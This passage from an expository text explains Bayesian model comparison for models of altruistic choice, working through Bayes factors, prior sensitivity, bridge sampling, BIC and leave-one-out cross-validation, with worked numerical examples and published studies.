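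All five models contain the same trade-off between one's own money and someone else's, so the 729 points measure the value of a better error rule. Over 72,000 choices, that is about 1% more probability assigned to each observed choice. In Charness and Rabin's 903 choices, moving from selfishness to linear altruism raised that probability by about 2% per choice. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the error rule can matter about as much as whether the model includes altruism.

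The scores in the table are nearly equal, so the choices about money alone didn't show where the noise came from. When Witzig fitted those choices together with the number task, leaving out the noise in people's sense of their own γ made the predictions of altruistic choices considerably worse. People seem unsure how much they care, as well as how much is at stake. Students who did better on tests of reasoning and numeracy also had lower estimates of both kinds of noise, which is some evidence that these parameters measure something real about the person.

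### What response times add

A 60% choice rate can come from a weak preference with little noise or a strong preference with a lot of noise. Response times can help distinguish the two, because people usually take longer to choose when they are close to indifferent.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for judgments such as which way a cloud of dots is moving, explains why. It assumes that the person keeps a running tally of the evidence for one option over the other. In the version for social choices, the tally V changes at each small step of time by:

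d × [(x_A − x_B) + γ(y_A − y_B)] + random noise

The tally starts at zero, and she chooses A if it reaches +1 or B if it reaches −1. The drift parameter d sets how strongly the tally responds to the utility difference in square brackets. If the steps are small, the choice probabilities follow the logit rule, with λ equal to 2d divided by the variance of the noise. The model therefore makes the same predictions about choices as the logit rule, and also predicts how long they take.

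In the 60% example, suppose the selfish chooser and the altruist have the same d. The selfish chooser's lower λ then means that her tally has five times the variance. Its larger random steps carry it to a threshold sooner, so she decides between (10, 2) and (8, 8) about five times as fast as the altruist. But if her λ is lower because her d is lower, she and the altruist take equally long. Comparing people's speeds therefore requires an assumption about why their precision differs.

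Comparing one person's speed across choices is safer. The selfish chooser should take as long to choose between (10, 2) and (8, 8) as between (10, 2) and (8, 2), because (10, 2) gives her $2 more in both cases. The altruist should take about 30% longer over the choice with (8, 8), because her preference there is weaker.

Krajbich, Hare and colleagues (2015), in *A Common Mechanism Underlying Food Choice and Social Decisions*, tested whether the same process operates in different kinds of choice. They used a model they had already fitted to food choices to predict different participants' choices and response times in three dictator games and an ultimatum game. They set the weight on the other person's payoff at 0.3, the weight that people in the food experiment had given to an item while they weren't looking at it. They made the weight negative in the ultimatum game to account for people who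 turn down unfair offers.

On average, the predictions were off by 5.1% for choices and 5.9% for response times. With Fehr and Schmidt's utility function in the same process, the errors were 9.0% and 10.7%. Two of the three dictator games included a third person who always received the same amount as the chooser. Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages over the other people, so it halves the weight on the recipient. Krajbich and colleagues left the weight at 0.3, and their error for choices was smaller in both games (4.5% against 8.0% in one, and 7.4% against 8.8% in the other). On response times, Fehr and Schmidt's formula did slightly better in the first of these games and slightly worse in the second.

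These predictions are for averages over many people, and they required rescaling the payoffs to the range of values in each experiment. Like Wilcox's proposal, this rescaling makes the noise depend on the options offered. Krajbich and colleagues concede that the match between the weight in the food experiment and the weight on other people's money may be a coincidence.

Response times alone can reveal preferences. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) recorded 16 people making dictator-game choices. They estimated each person's preferred division twice, once from the choices alone and once from the response times alone using a drift-diffusion model. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83.

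They then asked 46 observers to watch 12 decisions by each of these people and estimate the division that person preferred. Observers who saw the options and the response times, but not the choices, did better than chance. Their final estimates correlated at 0.41 with the true preferences, compared with 0.84 for observers who saw only the choices. The correlation was also 0.84 for observers who saw both, so they gained nothing from the response times once they knew the choices. An ideal Bayesian observer would have learned considerably more from the response times alone than the human observers did.

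A slow choice is good evidence of a weak preference only if the options were equally easy to read. In Witzig's experiment, decisions took longest where the fitted model implied that the student was nearly indifferent, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. But the students who had to add up sums took 2.0 seconds per decision on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the others, and they had no reason to care less about the outcome.

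## The Bayes factor, worked through on ten choices

The likelihoods so far used a fixed error rate. In practice, an analyst doesn't know how often a person errs and has to learn about errors and preferences from the same choices. The Bayes factor accounts for this by averaging over possible error rates, and ten choices are enough to show how.

Suppose the woman from the laboratory makes ten choices. In each, the first division gives her $2 more and the second gives the stranger $6 more, as with (10, 2) and (8, 8), though the starting amounts vary. A selfish rule always favours the first division, while an altruistic rule with γ = 0.5 always favours the second, because $6 for the stranger is worth $3 to her, more than the $2 she gives up. She chooses the first division seven times and the second three times.

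### When the error rate is known

Under the constant tremble, she departs from her rule with probability ε, whatever is at stake. If her rule is selfish, she followed it seven times and slipped three times, which has a likelihood of (1 − ε)⁷ε³. If it is altruistic, she followed it three times and slipped seven times, so the likelihood is (1 − ε)³ε⁷. Dividing the first by the second gives:

Bayes factor = ((1 − ε)/ε)⁴

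The exponent is four because each generous choice cancels one selfish choice, and seven minus three is four. If she rarely slips (ε = 0.1), the factor is 9⁴, or 6,561, which is overwhelming evidence of selfishness. If she often slips (ε = 0.4), it is 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, which is weak evidence.

These likelihoods are for the exact sequence of choices. An analyst who recorded only the count would multiply both by 120, the number of possible orders, and get the same ratio. The ratio is also the same whether the experimenter planned to stop after ten choices or to continue until the third generous one. Lindley (1957) points out in *A Statistical Paradox* that the likelihood doesn't depend on such stopping rules, whereas an ordinary significance test does.

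### When it has to be averaged out

If ε is unknown, the analyst needs a prior for it. A simple one makes every value between 0 and 0.5 equally probable. (Above 0.5, a "selfish" person would choose generously more often than not.) The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over this prior. For any model M with parameters θ, the formula is:

p(data | M) = ∫ p(data | θ, M) × p(θ | M) dθ

For the selfish rule, the marginal likelihood is 2∫ε³(1 − ε)⁷dε, with ε running from 0 to 0.5, which equals 1,344 in a million. For the altruistic rule, it is 172 in a million. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, 7.8.

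The result is much closer to 5.1 than to 6,561 because the analyst averages the likelihoods before dividing them. The ratio is 6,561 at ε = 0.1, but neither rule makes the choices very probable at that setting, so it adds little to either average. The selfish rule gets most of its average from settings around ε = 0.3. The altruistic rule does best at ε = 0.5, where it is the same as tossing a coin, and gets most of its average from settings not far below that.

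*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes the marginal likelihood as a prediction, the probability of seeing these data calculated before any data were available. A model does well if it gave high probability to the choices that were made, and the analyst isn't allowed to pick the best ε after seeing them. For most models the integral has no closed-form solution, so analysts usually compute it numerically.

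### From the factor to a probability

The Bayes factor describes how far the data should move an opinion, whatever the opinion was:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the probability of one model divided by that of the other before seeing the data. If an analyst considers the two rules equally probable, the posterior odds are 7.8 to 1, which gives selfishness a posterior probability of 7.8/8.8, or 89%. If a second analyst considers altruism four times as probable as selfishness, her prior odds are 1 to 4 and her posterior odds are about 2 to 1, which gives selfishness a probability of 66%. Both analysts agree on the Bayes factor even though they reach different conclusions about the woman, which is a good reason to report it separately.

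With more than two models, the posterior probability of each is its marginal likelihood times its prior probability, divided by the sum of those products over all the models. Each model's posterior probability therefore depends on which other models are included in the comparison.

Two verbal scales are in common use. Jeffreys proposed one, which Kass and Raftery simplified by merging two of its categories. They also proposed the other, which is slightly stricter.

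| Jeffreys's scale, simplified | Kass and Raftery's scale |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 3.2: not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3: not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10: substantial | 3 to 20: positive |
| 10 to 100: strong | 20 to 150: strong |
| Over 100: decisive | Over 150: very strong |

A factor of 7.8 is "substantial" on one scale and "positive" on the other. Kass and Raftery call such labels rough descriptions, and the right standard depends on what is at stake. They cite an argument that a court should convict on forensic evidence alone only if the posterior odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1.

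### Adding a coin-flip model

The factor of 6,561 at ε = 0.1 favors the selfish rule over its rival, but it doesn't show that the selfish rule describes her well. To check whether it does, we can add a model in which she follows neither rule and flips a coin for each choice. This model has no parameters and gives any sequence of ten choices a probability of 1/1024, or about 977 in a million.

| Model | Marginal likelihood, per million |
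| --- | --- |
| Selfish, ε = 0.1 | 478 |
| Altruistic, ε = 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Selfish, ε unknown | 1,344 |
| Altruistic, ε unknown | 172 |
| Coin flip | 977 |

A large Bayes factor can favour a poor model over a much worse one. The selfish rule with ε = 0.1 beats the altruistic rule by thousands to one because, at the same error rate, the altruistic rule requires seven errors in the ten choices and the selfish rule only three. But the selfish rule still fits badly, since someone who errs one time in ten will make three or more errors in ten choices only 7% of the time. A coin-flip model beats it by about 2 to 1.

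If the analyst considers only the two rules with ε = 0.1 and gives them equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of selfishness is over 99.9%. If the analyst adds the coin as a third candidate with the same prior probability, it drops to 33% for the same choices.

Leaving ε unknown helps the selfish rule, because the rule can then allow for a higher error rate. The Bayes factor now favors it over the coin, but only by 1.4 to 1, which is barely worth mentioning on either scale. If the analyst starts with equal probabilities for the coin and the two rules with unknown ε, she ends up with 54% for selfishness, 39% for the coin and 7% for altruism, which seems about right for seven selfish choices out of ten.

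### The penalty for flexibility

Another model could let the share of selfish choices be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally probable in advance. Its best setting is a share of 0.7, which gives the choices a probability of 2,224 in a million. The selfish rule gives them the same probability at its own best setting, ε = 0.3, so the models tie when compared at their best settings.

But the flexible model's marginal likelihood is only 758 in a million, so the Bayes factor favors the selfish rule with unknown ε over it by 1.8 to 1, and even the coin by 1.3 to 1. The flexible model does worse because its prior has to add up to one and puts half its weight on shares below 0.5, where these choices are improbable. The formula for the marginal likelihood has no separate penalty for flexibility. The flexible model covers the shares allowed by the selfish and altruistic rules combined, and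 its 758 is the average of their 1,344 and 172.

The penalty also appears if the analyst predicts the choices one at a time and updates after each one. Kass and Raftery show that the log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each observed choice just before it is made. Before the first choice, the selfish rule with unknown ε gives a selfish choice a probability of 0.75, and the flexible model gives it 0.5. If the woman's first two choices are selfish, the selfish rule leads by 1.75 to 1, and the other eight choices leave that lead almost unchanged. After all ten choices, the two models' predictions are nearly the same, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.67 for an eleventh selfish choice.

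A flexible model scores higher than a specific one when the specific one is wrong. If the woman had made seven generous choices instead of three, the flexible model would still have scored 758, while the selfish rule would have dropped to 172.

### Widening the prior on the altruism weight

The constant tremble depends only on which option is better. To see what happens when the amount of altruism is unknown, suppose instead that she follows the logit rule with λ = 1. The utility difference in every round is 2 − 6γ, so a selfish person (γ = 0) takes the selfish division 88% of the time. The probability of the ten choices is then 697 in a million for a selfish person and 2,224 in a million for the best-fitting altruist, who has γ = 0.19.

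The altruistic model needs a prior for γ. In the table below, every value between zero and some upper limit is equally probable, and only the limit changes.

| Upper limit for γ | Marginal likelihood of altruism, per million | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1,698 | 2.4 to 1 for altruism |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | 1.7 to 1 for altruism |
| 1 | 607 | 1.1 to 1 for selfishness |
| 2 | 304 | 2.3 to 1 for selfishness |
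| 10 | 61 | 11 to 1 for selfishness |

The choices are the same in every row. Values of γ above about 0.6 make them very improbable, so raising the prior's upper limit from 1 to 10 adds almost nothing to the integral but cuts the prior density to a tenth. The marginal likelihood therefore also falls to about a tenth. An analyst who chose the wide prior to be open-minded about γ would find strong evidence, on Jeffreys's scale, that γ is zero.

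Unlike the Bayes factor, the posterior distribution of γ barely changes when the limit is raised above 1. Analysts who are used to estimating parameters learn that a vague prior does little harm, and then use vague priors in model comparison, where they do harm. As Kass and Raftery note, estimation and model comparison can even seem to contradict each other. With the limit at 2, the best estimate of γ is well above zero, but the Bayes factor favours zero. This happens because selfishness, though it doesn't explain the choices well, still predicted them better than altruism with such a vague prior.

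M. S. Bartlett pointed out this problem in 1957, in a comment on Lindley's paper. *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is* (Lovric, 2025) quotes his remark that an infinitely wide prior leads to "the silly answer" that the simpler hypothesis is certain. Statisticians often call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, but Lovric argues that the name belongs to a different problem, caused by more data rather than a wider prior. *On the Jeffreys–Lindley's Paradox* (2013), however, takes the paradox to be a warning about infinitely wide priors.

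### What happens with 10,000 choices

Lindley's own problem also arises with the coin and the flexible model. Suppose someone makes 10,000 choices and 5,098 of them are selfish. A significance test narrowly rejects coin-flipping at the 5% level, but the Bayes factor favours the coin over the flexible model by about 12 to 1. A share of 50.98% would be a little surprising from a coin, but a share that close to 50% would be a much bigger coincidence if it could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

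In Lindley's example, the simpler hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, and the result is always just significant at the 5% level. With 10 observations, the hypothesis's probability falls to 16%. With about 300 it stays at 50%, and with 100,000 it rises to 95%. Lindley concluded that significance at the 5% level doesn't mean the same thing in a small sample as in a large one.

Lovric blames the conflict on hypotheses that fix a parameter at exactly one value, and would replace them with hypotheses that allow a range. For the woman, the analyst would test whether γ is below, say, 0.02 instead of whether it is zero. The analyst then has to decide how much altruism is too little to matter, but that is easier to discuss than the width of a prior. Lindley defended exact hypotheses for cases where one value really is special, such as the success rate of a supposed telepath with no real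 powers. It isn't clear that γ = 0 is special in this way. Pure selfishness is a natural starting point for an economist, but a person with γ = 0.001 would behave almost identically, so a theory in which the difference matters seems odd.

### Do the priors decide the result?

Critics object that anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the right prior, and the table for γ seems to confirm this. Statisticians who use Bayesian methods share the worry. Berger and Sellke (1987), working through one of Jeffreys's tests, called the choice of the prior's scale "particularly troubling".

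The prior on the error rate can matter even more. An analyst who is sure that nobody errs more than 20% of the time might make ε uniform between 0 and 0.2. The Bayes factor for the selfish rule over the altruistic one then rises from 7.8 to 685, but the marginal likelihood of the selfish rule falls from 1,344 to 610 in a million, which is lower than the coin's.

One reply is that priors can be criticised like any other assumption, because they have implications for behaviour. A uniform prior up to γ = 10 implies a 90% chance that the woman values the stranger's money more than her own, which is hard to defend. Bland's prior for the dictator game implies a 1% chance. A prior that meets his requirements gives roughly 2 to 1 in favour of altruism for these ten choices. People can reasonably argue for 3% instead of 1%, but that hardly changes the result.

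The other reply is to try several priors and report the Bayes factor under each. Kass and Raftery suggest halving and doubling the spread. If the analyst's main prior for γ has its limit at 0.5, halving the limit gives 2.4 to 1 for altruism and doubling it gives 1.1 to 1 for selfishness. The favored model changes, but the evidence is never worth more than a bare mention, so the ten choices don't settle the question.

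If λ is 1, these choices can favour altruism by at most 3.2 to 1, whatever the prior on γ. The Bayes factor reaches that limit when the prior puts all its probability on the best-fitting value, γ = 0.19. There is no similar limit in the other direction, because a wide enough prior on γ can make the Bayes factor favour the simpler model by any amount. A Bayes factor that favours the simpler model therefore needs closer checking than one that favours the more complex model.

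These checks have to include λ. Kass and Raftery report that the prior on a parameter the models share often has little effect, but this depends on the shared parameter being roughly unrelated to the one being tested. Here λ and γ are tightly linked, as they were in the 60% example. If λ is 0.42 instead of 1, a purely selfish person takes the selfish division 70% of the time, and no value of γ can improve on that.

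### A factor of 65 for helping the poorest

Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest*, used a Bayes factor to compare two reasons for disliking unequal divisions, a maximin concern for whoever gets least and a dislike of spread-out payoffs. Taking money from the richest person reduces the spread but does nothing for the poorest.

Thirty-six students at the University of Tokyo each made 48 choices between two ways of dividing money among three strangers. They had no money of their own at stake. The researchers drew one of the choices at random and paid the strangers accordingly. One option always had the larger total, while the other had a higher minimum and a smaller spread. The students took the more equal option 73% of the time.

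The two utility functions were:

Maximin: U = δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total

Variance: U = average payoff − k × variance of the payoffs

The first function is Charness and Rabin's for a chooser who cares only about the social good (w = 1). In the second, k measures how much the chooser dislikes variance. The Bayes factor was 65 in favour of maximin, which is "strong" on both scales in the table above.

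The priors matter here for the reason Bartlett gave. The weight δ has to lie between 0 and 1, so even a vague prior can't spread it very far. But k can be any number, and a vague prior on it could have made the variance model lose however well it fitted. Ueshima and Kameda used a vague prior for δ and an informative one for k, and report that other priors didn't change their results, so the factor of 65 is less likely to be an artefact of the prior on k.

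A factor of 65 over 1,728 choices means that the maximin model gave each observed choice only about 0.24% more probability on average. The difference is small because, in this design, the option with the higher minimum always had the smaller spread too, so no round required a choice between the two. The models could differ only in how much probability they gave the more equal option in each round. The gaps in minimum and in spread were also correlated across rounds (0.49), and students with a high δ nearly always had a high k (a correlation of 0.91).

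The Bayes factor also doesn't show that either model is good. As with the coin, it would help to compare both with a simple rule, such as one that picks the more equal option 73% of the time whatever the amounts. The variance model uses a different measure from the one the students saw. The column labelled "Variance" on their screens showed the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that stays the same if every payoff doubles, whereas the variance quadruples. A student who responded to the number on the screen wouldn't fit the variance formula exactly.

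The analysis of the students' mouse movements used the Gini coefficient, so it provides some evidence that avoids this mismatch. The researchers recorded the cursor's path in each round and estimated how strongly each gap pulled it towards the more equal option. The gap in minimum began to have an effect about half a second into the round, when a little under a third of the movement time had passed. The gap in the Gini coefficient began to have this effect only after the halfway point. For a short time before that, a larger gap seemed to push the cursor the other way. Ueshima and Kameda suspect that this happened because the two gaps are correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

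## Computing the comparison for one real person

The marginal likelihood of the woman's ten choices was an integral over one parameter, either an error rate or an altruism weight. Models of real data usually need several parameters, so the analyst estimates the integral by simulation. Bland does this for the first participant in Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk's data, who chose between two divisions of money 78 times.

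Bland compares selfishness, linear altruism and Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion, each with a logit rule. The parameters γ, α and β each have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.67. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt, Bland allows negative values, so the third model also covers people who enjoy being ahead. The logarithm of λ has a normal prior with mean −5.76 and standard deviation 2.11. At the prior median, λ is about 0.003, and a selfish person chooses the option that pays them 100 units more 58% of the time.

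### Why draws from the prior are wasteful

The obvious way to estimate the marginal likelihood is to draw thousands of parameter settings from the prior, calculate the likelihood at each one and take the mean. With enough draws, this gives the right answer. But if the data have narrowed the parameters down a lot, most of the draws have a likelihood close to zero. The mean then depends on the few draws with a high likelihood, and can change a lot when the analyst reruns the simulation.

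The problem gets worse with each parameter. If the data rule out nine tenths of every parameter's prior range, one draw in ten is useful for a model with one parameter, but only one in a thousand for inequality aversion, which has three. *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (Gronau, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with 128 parameters for 30 people. At the same rate, only one draw in 10<sup>128</sup> would be useful, too few for any computer to find one.

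### Bridge sampling

It makes more sense to draw from the posterior, where the likelihood is high. Standard simulation methods can do this without knowing the marginal likelihood, because they only need to know how probable one setting is relative to another. Bayes' rule then seems to give the answer, since at any setting θ:

marginal likelihood = likelihood × prior / posterior density

The likelihood and the prior are easy to calculate, but the height of the posterior isn't, because the draws show only its shape. Bridge sampling, which Meng and Wong set out in 1996, puts a known distribution in place of the posterior and corrects for the mismatch. In the version that Gronau and colleagues explain, the analyst takes these steps:

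1. Draw many settings from the posterior, with each parameter on a scale that has no limits (ln λ instead of λ, for example).
2. Fit a normal distribution, g, to half of these draws. Keep the other half for the estimate, because using the same draws for both can make it too low.
3. Draw an equal number of settings from g.
4. For every setting from g and every setting kept from the posterior, calculate r = likelihood × prior / g(θ).
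5. Guess the marginal likelihood, p, and update the guess until it stops changing:

new p = (average of r/(r + p) over the draws from g) / (average of 1/(r + p) over the posterior draws)

If g matched the posterior exactly, r would equal the marginal likelihood at every draw, and the formula would return that value whatever the initial guess. When g is only roughly right, r is too high at some draws and too low at others, and the two averages correct for this. No single draw can dominate either average, because r/(r + p) is never above 1 and 1/(r + p) is never above 1/p. Importance sampling, an older method, averages r itself over the draws from g, so if g has thinner tails than the posterior, one draw far out in the tail can have an enormous r and ruin the estimate.

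Gronau and colleagues illustrate the methods with a person who gets 2 out of 10 true/false questions right. If every success rate was equally probable beforehand, the marginal likelihood is exactly 1/11, or 0.0909. Using batches of only 12 draws, they get 0.0945 by averaging over the prior, 0.0827 by importance sampling and 0.0902 by bridge sampling. Averaging over the prior works well here because the model has only one parameter and ten answers don't narrow its value much.

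### The result for 78 choices

Bland ran the R package that *bridgesampling* (2017) documents, and gave the three models equal prior probabilities.

| Model | Posterior probability | Bayes factor for selfishness over it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 0.771 | |
| Linear altruism | 0.155 | 5.0 |
| Inequality aversion | 0.074 | 10.4 |

Because the prior probabilities are equal, each Bayes factor is the ratio of two posterior probabilities. The ratios are 0.771/0.155, or about 5, and 0.771/0.074, or about 10. Both count as "positive" evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. The 77% posterior probability is conditional on one of these three models being true.

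The most flexible model comes last because its extra parameters hardly improve the fit. Bland's output implies that, when each model is fitted to all 78 choices, their total log probability is −38.5 under selfishness, −38.5 under linear altruism and −38.2 under inequality aversion. The two extra parameters make the choices only about 1.3 times as probable. The prior on α and β also gives a lot of weight to people who would pay heavily to close or widen a gap. Those parameter values predict this participant's choices badly, which lowers the average.

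An easy mistake in this calculation is to write the priors in the shorthand provided by Stan, the program Bland uses to draw from the posterior. The shorthand drops constant factors, which doesn't affect the posterior but changes the marginal likelihood. If Bland had used it, each normal prior on γ, α or β would have lost a factor of about 0.6, and the Bayes factors would have come out at roughly 3.0 and 3.7.

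### Three other ways to get the number

The Savage–Dickey ratio is a shortcut for nested models, where the simpler model fixes a parameter of the larger one. Selfishness is linear altruism with γ = 0, so:

Bayes factor for selfishness = posterior density at γ = 0 / prior density at γ = 0

Both densities come from the altruism model, so the analyst only has to fit that one. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior density at each γ by p(data | γ)/p(data) to give the posterior density. At γ = 0, the numerator is the marginal likelihood of the selfishness model if both models have the same prior on λ, as Bland's do.

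The ratio also helps to explain the Bayes factor of 5. Bland's prior has a density of 0.60 at γ = 0, so the posterior density there must be about 3.0. If the posterior is roughly normal and centred on zero, its standard deviation is about 0.13, a fifth of the prior's. The data support selfishness because they place γ close to zero when the prior allowed it to be much further away. Savage–Dickey works badly when zero is far in the tail of the posterior, because so few draws land there that the density is hard to estimate.

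Nested sampling, which the physicist John Skilling introduced in 2004, estimates the marginal likelihood by drawing from smaller and smaller parts of the prior. It is unrelated to nested models. The algorithm starts with, for example, 100 settings drawn from the prior. In each round, it records the setting with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a new draw from the part of the prior where the likelihood is higher. Each round cuts the remaining prior probability by about 1%. The marginal likelihood is the sum of the recorded likelihoods, each multiplied by the prior probability removed in that round. Reaching a region that holds a thousandth of the prior takes about 690 rounds. Reaching a millionth takes twice as many rounds, whereas simple draws from the prior would have to increase a thousandfold. The hard part is finding new draws as the likelihood threshold rises.

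The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) needs no simulation at all. Gideon Schwarz derived it in 1978 as an approximation for large samples:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the likelihood at the best-fitting setting. A lower BIC is better, and the Bayes factor for model 1 over model 2 is roughly exp((BIC₂ − BIC₁)/2). An extra parameter that doesn't improve the fit divides a model's Bayes factor by √n, which is 8.8 for 78 choices. BIC could therefore favour selfishness by at most 8.8 to 1 over linear altruism and 78 to 1 over inequality aversion. BIC doesn't use the analyst's prior, but in effect assumes one about as informative as a single choice. That prior is probably wider than Bland's, and so penalises the larger models more.

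### Predicting the choice that was left out

Cross-validation measures how well a model predicts choices that the analyst didn't use to fit it. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst fits the model to 77 of the 78 choices, records the log probability it gives to the remaining one, and repeats this until each choice has been left out once. The sum of these log probabilities is the held-out prediction score, and a score closer to zero is better.

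The marginal likelihood also sums log predictive probabilities, but its first prediction rests on the prior alone. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each choice after fitting the model to all of the person's other choices, so the prior usually matters much less, and the score penalizes a model little for having a vague prior.

Bland reports scores of −41.7 for selfishness, −43.9 for linear altruism and −46.4 for inequality aversion. The gaps between these scores are too large because his code passes the held-out probabilities to a function meant for ordinary fitted ones, which discounts them a second time. The table shows the scores with and without that extra discount, and the result of a simpler test in which he held out a single set of ten random choices.

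| Model | Leave-one-out, as reported | Without the extra discount | One random split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | −41.7 | −39.9 | −6.32 |
| Linear altruism | −43.9 | −40.9 | −6.25 |
| Inequality aversion | −46.4 | −41.8 | −6.30 |

A coin flip would score −54.1 on all 78 choices, so each model predicts this participant better than chance. But the models predict almost equally well. Without the extra discount, the typical probability of a held-out choice is 0.60 under selfishness and 0.59 under the other two. On the single split, linear altruism is ahead by a few hundredths, far too little to mean anything with ten choices. Bland also divided the choices into ten groups and held out each group in turn, and selfishness came first again.

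Leave-one-out requires 78 fits for each model. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry avoid this in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) by fitting the model once to all the choices, then reweighting the posterior draws to approximate a fit with one choice left out. Draws that gave the missing choice a low probability get more weight. *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, which applies the method to a visual perception task, explains that plain reweighting can be unstable because the posterior from all the data is usually narrower than the posterior with one observation missing. A few draws at the edge can then end up with most of the weight. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry's method smooths the largest weights and checks whether they are still too extreme.

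For the selfish model, Bland got this warning for 6 of the 78 choices. He recommends exact leave-one-out in such cases. The approximation seems accurate here, since its scores (−39.9, −40.9 and −41.7) are within about 0.1 of the exact scores without the extra discount. The six may be choices in which the participant's own payoff was the same under both options. The selfish model gives those a probability of one half whatever λ is, so every draw gets the same weight and there is no variation from which to compute the diagnostic.

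### The dispute over evidence and prediction

The Bayes factor and leave-one-out rank the three models in the same order here, but statisticians disagree about which to trust when the two conflict. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, object that leave-one-out can't give strong support to a simple model even when that model is exactly right. One of their examples compares the coin with the flexible model, in which every share of selfish choices was equally probable in advance. In the example, exactly half of the choices are selfish, which is the result that most favors the coin.

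| Number of choices | Bayes factor for the coin | Leave-one-out ratio for the coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 2.7 |

The ratio in the last column is the exponential of the difference in scores. It never rises above e (about 2.72), however many choices there are, because both models can use all the other choices to predict the missing one. Those choices don't change the coin's prediction, but they bring the flexible model's estimate of the share close to one half, so it predicts almost as well as the coin. With some priors, extra data that fit the coin model perfectly even reduce its lead.

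In large samples, leave-one-out can favor a simpler model by at most a factor of about e for each unnecessary parameter. For Bland's participant, that limits the ratio in favor of selfishness to about 2.7 against linear altruism and 7.4 against inequality aversion. The scores without the extra discount give ratios of 2.6 and 6.3, which are close to those limits, so their small size doesn't necessarily mean the evidence for selfishness is weak.

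Vehtari, Simpson, Yao and Gelman (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, reply that this is "a known and essentially unimportant property of the method". Their main argument against Bayes factors is that posterior model probabilities assume that one of the models is true. Surely nobody believes that the participant's mind computes x + γy and adds logit noise. If all the models are wrong, it isn't clear what a 77% probability refers to, but it is still meaningful to ask which model predicts best. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, about models of evolution, likewise finds Bayes factors inadequate for choosing the best approximation.

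Vehtari and colleagues also complain that Gronau and Wagenmakers ignore the uncertainty in the scores. Both sides agree that ignoring it makes no difference in the coin example, but it does in real data. In Bland's approximate scores, selfishness leads linear altruism by 1.0 with a standard error of 0.7, and inequality aversion by 1.7 with a standard error of 1.0. So it isn't certain that selfishness would predict new choices best.

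Vehtari and colleagues recommend stacking, which mixes the models' predictions in the proportions that best predict the held-out data, instead of choosing one model. In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) respond with a case of 10 successes in 20 trials and three hypotheses: that the success rate is below 25%, between 25% and 75%, or above 75%. Bayes' rule gives the middle hypothesis a probability of 99%. Stacking gives it a weight of zero and splits the weight equally between the two extremes, because their opposite errors cancel out and the mixture predicts slightly better. As Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge, stacking's developers intended it only for prediction, and the mixture does predict well. But the weights would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know which theory is right.

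They also reject the argument about truth, because they take a model's probability to describe only how plausible it is relative to the other candidates, given what the researcher already knows. They add that anyone who objects to probabilities for false models should also object to priors on those models' parameters, which leave-one-out uses too. This seems right as a defence of comparing wrong models, but it doesn't help much when every candidate is bad, as with the selfish rule that did worse than a coin flip.

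In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, Navarro (2019) doubts that simple examples like these tell scientists much, since scientists already know that their models are wrong in systematic ways. In her own example, a law that something always happens fails once in a very large number of trials. The Bayes factor then rejects the law in favour of a model in which every success rate was equally likely beforehand, even though the law was much closer to the truth. Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that one failure does refute the law, and that anyone who keeps it must mean "almost always", which is a third model. Models of choice already replace "always" with "almost always" by including an error rule.

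Navarro's other objection is harder to answer for choice data. She argues that quantitative scores mostly select models for their "ancillary assumptions", the parts a researcher adds to make a theory testable. In preference models, these include the error rule, and in Witzig's experiment changing the error rule accounted for almost all of the difference in scores. *What factors are most important in finding the best model* replies that scores are still more principled than judging by eye whether a model reproduces the main patterns, and that no clear line separates a theory's core from its ancillary assumptions. Even so, an analyst can check whether the utility functions keep the same ranking under a different error rule, which Bland's comparison does not do because it uses only the logit.

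The Bayes factor is better for judging whether the participant is selfish, as long as the priors are defensible. Leave-one-out is more direct for predicting the next choice, and in this case it hardly matters which of the three models the analyst uses. The analyst can also estimate γ instead of comparing models. If the posterior for γ is roughly normal, a Bayes factor of 5 implies that γ very probably lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so the participant would give up at most about 30 cents for the other person to gain a dollar. The estimate can't show that γ is exactly zero, but it does show how generous the participant could plausibly be, given the 78 choices.

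## Comparing models across a population

Bland's analysis covers one of the 174 people in the experiment, but economists usually want to know about the whole group. The obvious method, multiplying everyone's Bayes factors together or equivalently adding their logarithms, can give a badly wrong answer, as some invented results for eight people show. A positive logarithm favours selfishness over linear altruism.

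| Person | Log Bayes factor | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 for selfishness |
| B | 1.2 | 3.3 to 1 for selfishness |
| C | 1.8 | 6.0 to 1 for selfishness |
| D | 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 for selfishness |
| E | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 for selfishness |
| F | 1.4 | 4.1 to 1 for selfishness |
| G | 1.6 | 5.0 to 1 for selfishness |
| H | −15.0 | 3.3 million to 1 for altruism |
| Total | −5.0 | 148 to 1 for altruism |

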